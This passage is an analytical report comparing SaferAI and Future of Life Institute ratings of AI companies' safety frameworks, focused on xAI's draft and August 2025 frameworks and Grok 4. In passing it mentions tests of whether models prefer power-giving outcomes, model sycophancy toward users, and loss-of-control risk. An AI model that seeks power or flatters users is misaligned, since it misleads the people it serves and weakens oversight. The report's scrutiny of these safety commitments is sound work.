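Some of the coverage was less accurate about what SaferAI had measured. Semafor wrote that a score of 100 percent meant a company had implemented its safeguards in an exemplary way, but SaferAI had read only the frameworks and had not checked whether companies implemented them. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) that AI developers were generally improving, which is hard to reconcile with the lower scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. MLex also reported that SaferAI had scored companies against texts such as the EU's code of practice. Stelling and colleagues describe the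 criteria as similar to parts of that code, but derived from SaferAI's own work on risk management.

### How the companies responded

Google DeepMind objected to both reports. A spokesperson told TIME that they "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts" and that the company's approach went well beyond what the reports captured. This is correct as a description of SaferAI's method, and Campos did not really dispute it. He said Google did some good safety research but scored low because its policies contained few solid commitments. He also called its release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure".

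The disagreement is therefore mostly about SaferAI's rule of counting only frameworks. Google DeepMind's objection is a good reason not to read the ranking as a measure of how safe the companies are, though it does not refute the rule.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME's request for comment. No response from xAI was found in the TIME, Semafor or MLex coverage, though it may have responded elsewhere.

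### Why another index put xAI above Meta

The Future of Life Institute ranked the same five companies in a different order:

| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ (2.64) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.10) |
| Meta | 22% | D (1.06) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C− (1.76) |
| xAI | 18% | D (1.23) |

The Institute asked six experts to grade the companies on safety frameworks and five other areas: risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The experts looked at research papers, news reports and company policies, along with nonpublic information that companies chose to provide.

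Meta's lead over xAI in SaferAI's ratings came from risk identification, mainly the attack scenarios in Meta's framework. This strength counts for much less in a rating where the framework is only one of six areas. Stelling and colleagues give a similar explanation for placing Meta above Google DeepMind when others rank them the other way round. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

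The gap between xAI and Meta in the Institute's index was also small, at 0.17 grade points, and both companies got a D. xAI benefited from the timing of the scoring. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the experts finished scoring in early July and did not take the release of Grok 4 into account.

### Grok 4 and the promise to share results

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, as the journalist Beatrice Nolan reported on the day SaferAI's ratings came out. Stelling and colleagues count this as a broken promise, because xAI had committed in the draft to share its evaluation results.

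xAI could have defended itself on the wording. The draft did not cover models already in development, and the "relevant audiences" to whom it promised results need not include the public. But SaferAI had given this promise 90 percent in June. If xAI could keep the promise while telling the public nothing about its most important new model, the score was far too high. If it could not, then xAI broke one of its best-rated commitments within weeks.

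### What xAI changed in August

xAI replaced the draft on 20 August 2025, three months after its own deadline. The new framework is firmer than the draft in some places and weaker in others:

| | Draft framework | August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models not yet in development | xAI's models, "such as Grok" |
| How an attack could unfold | No account | A five-step account for biological and chemical weapons |
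| Tests of dangerous knowledge and skills | Six tests, each with an example limit | Five of the same tests, without limits |
| Limit on harmful answers | None separate from the test limits | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions answered |
| Lying under pressure (the MASK test) | Example limit of less than 50% | Actual limit of less than 50% |
| Outside testers | Will attack Grok's safeguards | May receive unredacted versions of xAI's publications |
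| Imminent threat of serious harm | Notify law enforcement immediately | "May notify" law enforcement if xAI thinks it warranted |

The most useful addition is the account of how someone might develop a biological or chemical weapon, which fills much of the draft's most obvious gap. xAI worked on the account with outside experts, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, and used it to design filters that block answers at the critical steps. Stelling and colleagues call it the industry's leading practice.

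xAI had no equivalent for cyberattacks. It wrote that it was still working out the critical steps, and that for the time being it relied on training its models to refuse criminal requests. It justified this by citing outside assessments that put its models below the level of a human professional. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it concluded that its models generally posed an acceptable risk, because it was reasonably confident that they had not learned any sensitive nuclear information and because governments control the materials strictly.

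xAI removed its example limits on dangerous knowledge and skills a few weeks after Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber. The timing looks bad, and xAI gave no explanation. But the limits were poor to begin with, since models from other companies had already passed several of them. The new limit of 1 in 20 is clearer because it measures whether the safeguards work, not how much the model knows. However, it covers only biology and chemistry, and xAI measures it with an internal set of questions. The August framework has no numerical limit for cyberattacks.

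xAI also dropped the draft's proposed tests of what a model values, such as whether it prefers outcomes that give it power. In their place it added a test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, without setting a limit.

Stelling and colleagues argue that when a company changes its framework without publishing its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or is backing away from a promise. They contrast this with Anthropic, which removed its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026 but published a long explanation, so readers can dispute its reasons.

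### The August framework's 16 percent

SaferAI scored the August framework in its December 2025 paper on twelve companies, which it later revised. In the revised version, xAI has 16 percent, level with the chipmaker NVIDIA and just below the median of 18. The scores run from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 for Anthropic. xAI is again last of the five companies in TIME's article, and its score for risk treatment is the lowest of all twelve. (The company in third place, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, had help from SaferAI in writing its framework, which SaferAI discloses.)

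The paper's detailed table lists xAI at 17 percent instead of 16. The difference comes from one criterion, naming the people responsible for each risk, on which xAI scores 75 percent in the table and 25 percent in the main text. The lower score fits the August framework better. In the draft, xAI gave examples of risks that would each have an owner, but in August it wrote only that it would "integrate the approach of designating risk owners". The paper's profile of xAI still includes praise for the draft's examples, so SaferAI seems not to have updated every part of its assessment.

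It would be easy to read the fall from 19 percent in June to 16 as a sign that xAI's framework got worse. But SaferAI had also changed some of its criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta provide a rough check, because SaferAI scored the same frameworks from them both times:

| | xAI, June | xAI, paper | Change for xAI | Change for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 5% | 22% | +17 | −2, +5, −10 |
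| Risk analysis and evaluation | 31% | 21% | −10 | −5, −6, −9 |
| Risk treatment | 18% | 5% | −13 | +1, +2, +1 |
| Risk governance | 23% | 16% | −7 | +1, −3, 0 |
| **Total** | 19% | 16% | −3 | −2, −1, −5 |

xAI's total fell by about as much as the totals of companies that had changed nothing. Its scores for identification, treatment and governance moved much more than theirs, which suggests that most of those changes came from xAI's text.

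xAI's score for risk identification rose mainly because the new account of biological and chemical weapons lifted its score for risk modelling from 1 percent to 31. SaferAI was scoring risk modelling more harshly over the same period, and Meta's score fell from 69 to 41, Anthropic's from 41 to 29 and OpenAI's from 36 to 18.

The risk treatment score fell largely because xAI removed its promise to have outside red teams attack Grok's safeguards. That promise had earned points on several criteria, and SaferAI now gave xAI 0 both for outside verification of safeguards and for letting third parties repeat its safeguard tests. The removal lowered the external audit score from 50 to 10, which explains much of the fall in governance. Weaker wording on emergencies also lowered the governance score.

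xAI's score for risk tolerance, part of risk analysis and evaluation, fell from 57 percent to 13 percent even though xAI had kept its sentence about 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. The reworded criteria called for a tolerance covering all risks, and xAI's sentence leaves out loss of control. SaferAI also stopped giving credit for a probability that xAI had never stated, cutting the two scores for numerical tolerance from 75 and 50 to 0. The new scores are more accurate, but they lowered xAI's total by almost 4 points, more than the total's whole fall from 19 to 16 percent.

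A few other scores changed more than the text did. xAI's score for sharing test results fell from 90 to 25 percent, though the sentence on benchmark results is nearly the same in both documents. Its score for its policy on halting rose from 10 to 50 percent. Stelling and colleagues base the 50 on a passage saying xAI "may" shut down a system that is making a catastrophe more likely, but the draft had a similar passage, so this rise is hard to justify. The score for covering the known risks also rose, from 25 to 50 percent, although both documents cover much the same risks.

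If SaferAI had kept these scores and the risk tolerance score at their June levels, the August framework would have scored about 18 percent, so the two documents are roughly equal on SaferAI's scale. xAI gained from explaining one kind of attack in detail and lost about as much by withdrawing its promises to outsiders.

The paper may also have overlooked a threshold that xAI does set. Stelling and colleagues write that no company sets a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a refusal rate above 99 percent, and they give xAI 0 for this. But xAI's limit of 1 answer in 20 amounts to a refusal rate above 95 percent. The limit covers too few risks to deserve a high score, but 0 seems too low. Even full marks on this criterion would have added less than one point to xAI's total.

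### Later frameworks and ratings

The Future of Life Institute published its next index in December 2025. xAI came fourth of eight companies, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and ahead of Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to Fortune (2025). But Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) described a massive and widening gap between the top three companies and the rest. The Institute had collected evidence until 8 November, so its reviewers could consider the August framework. Unlike Meta, xAI had also answered the Institute's questions about its safety practices.

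xAI published another document, its Frontier AI Framework, in December 2025. The 16 percent does not cover it, because SaferAI's revised paper still scores the August framework.

In the Institute's July 2026 index, xAI fell three places to seventh of nine companies. The index covered one more company than in December, which could account for at most one of those places. This time xAI did not answer the survey, and neither did Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers relied mostly on public material, so xAI's failure to respond may explain only part of the fall.
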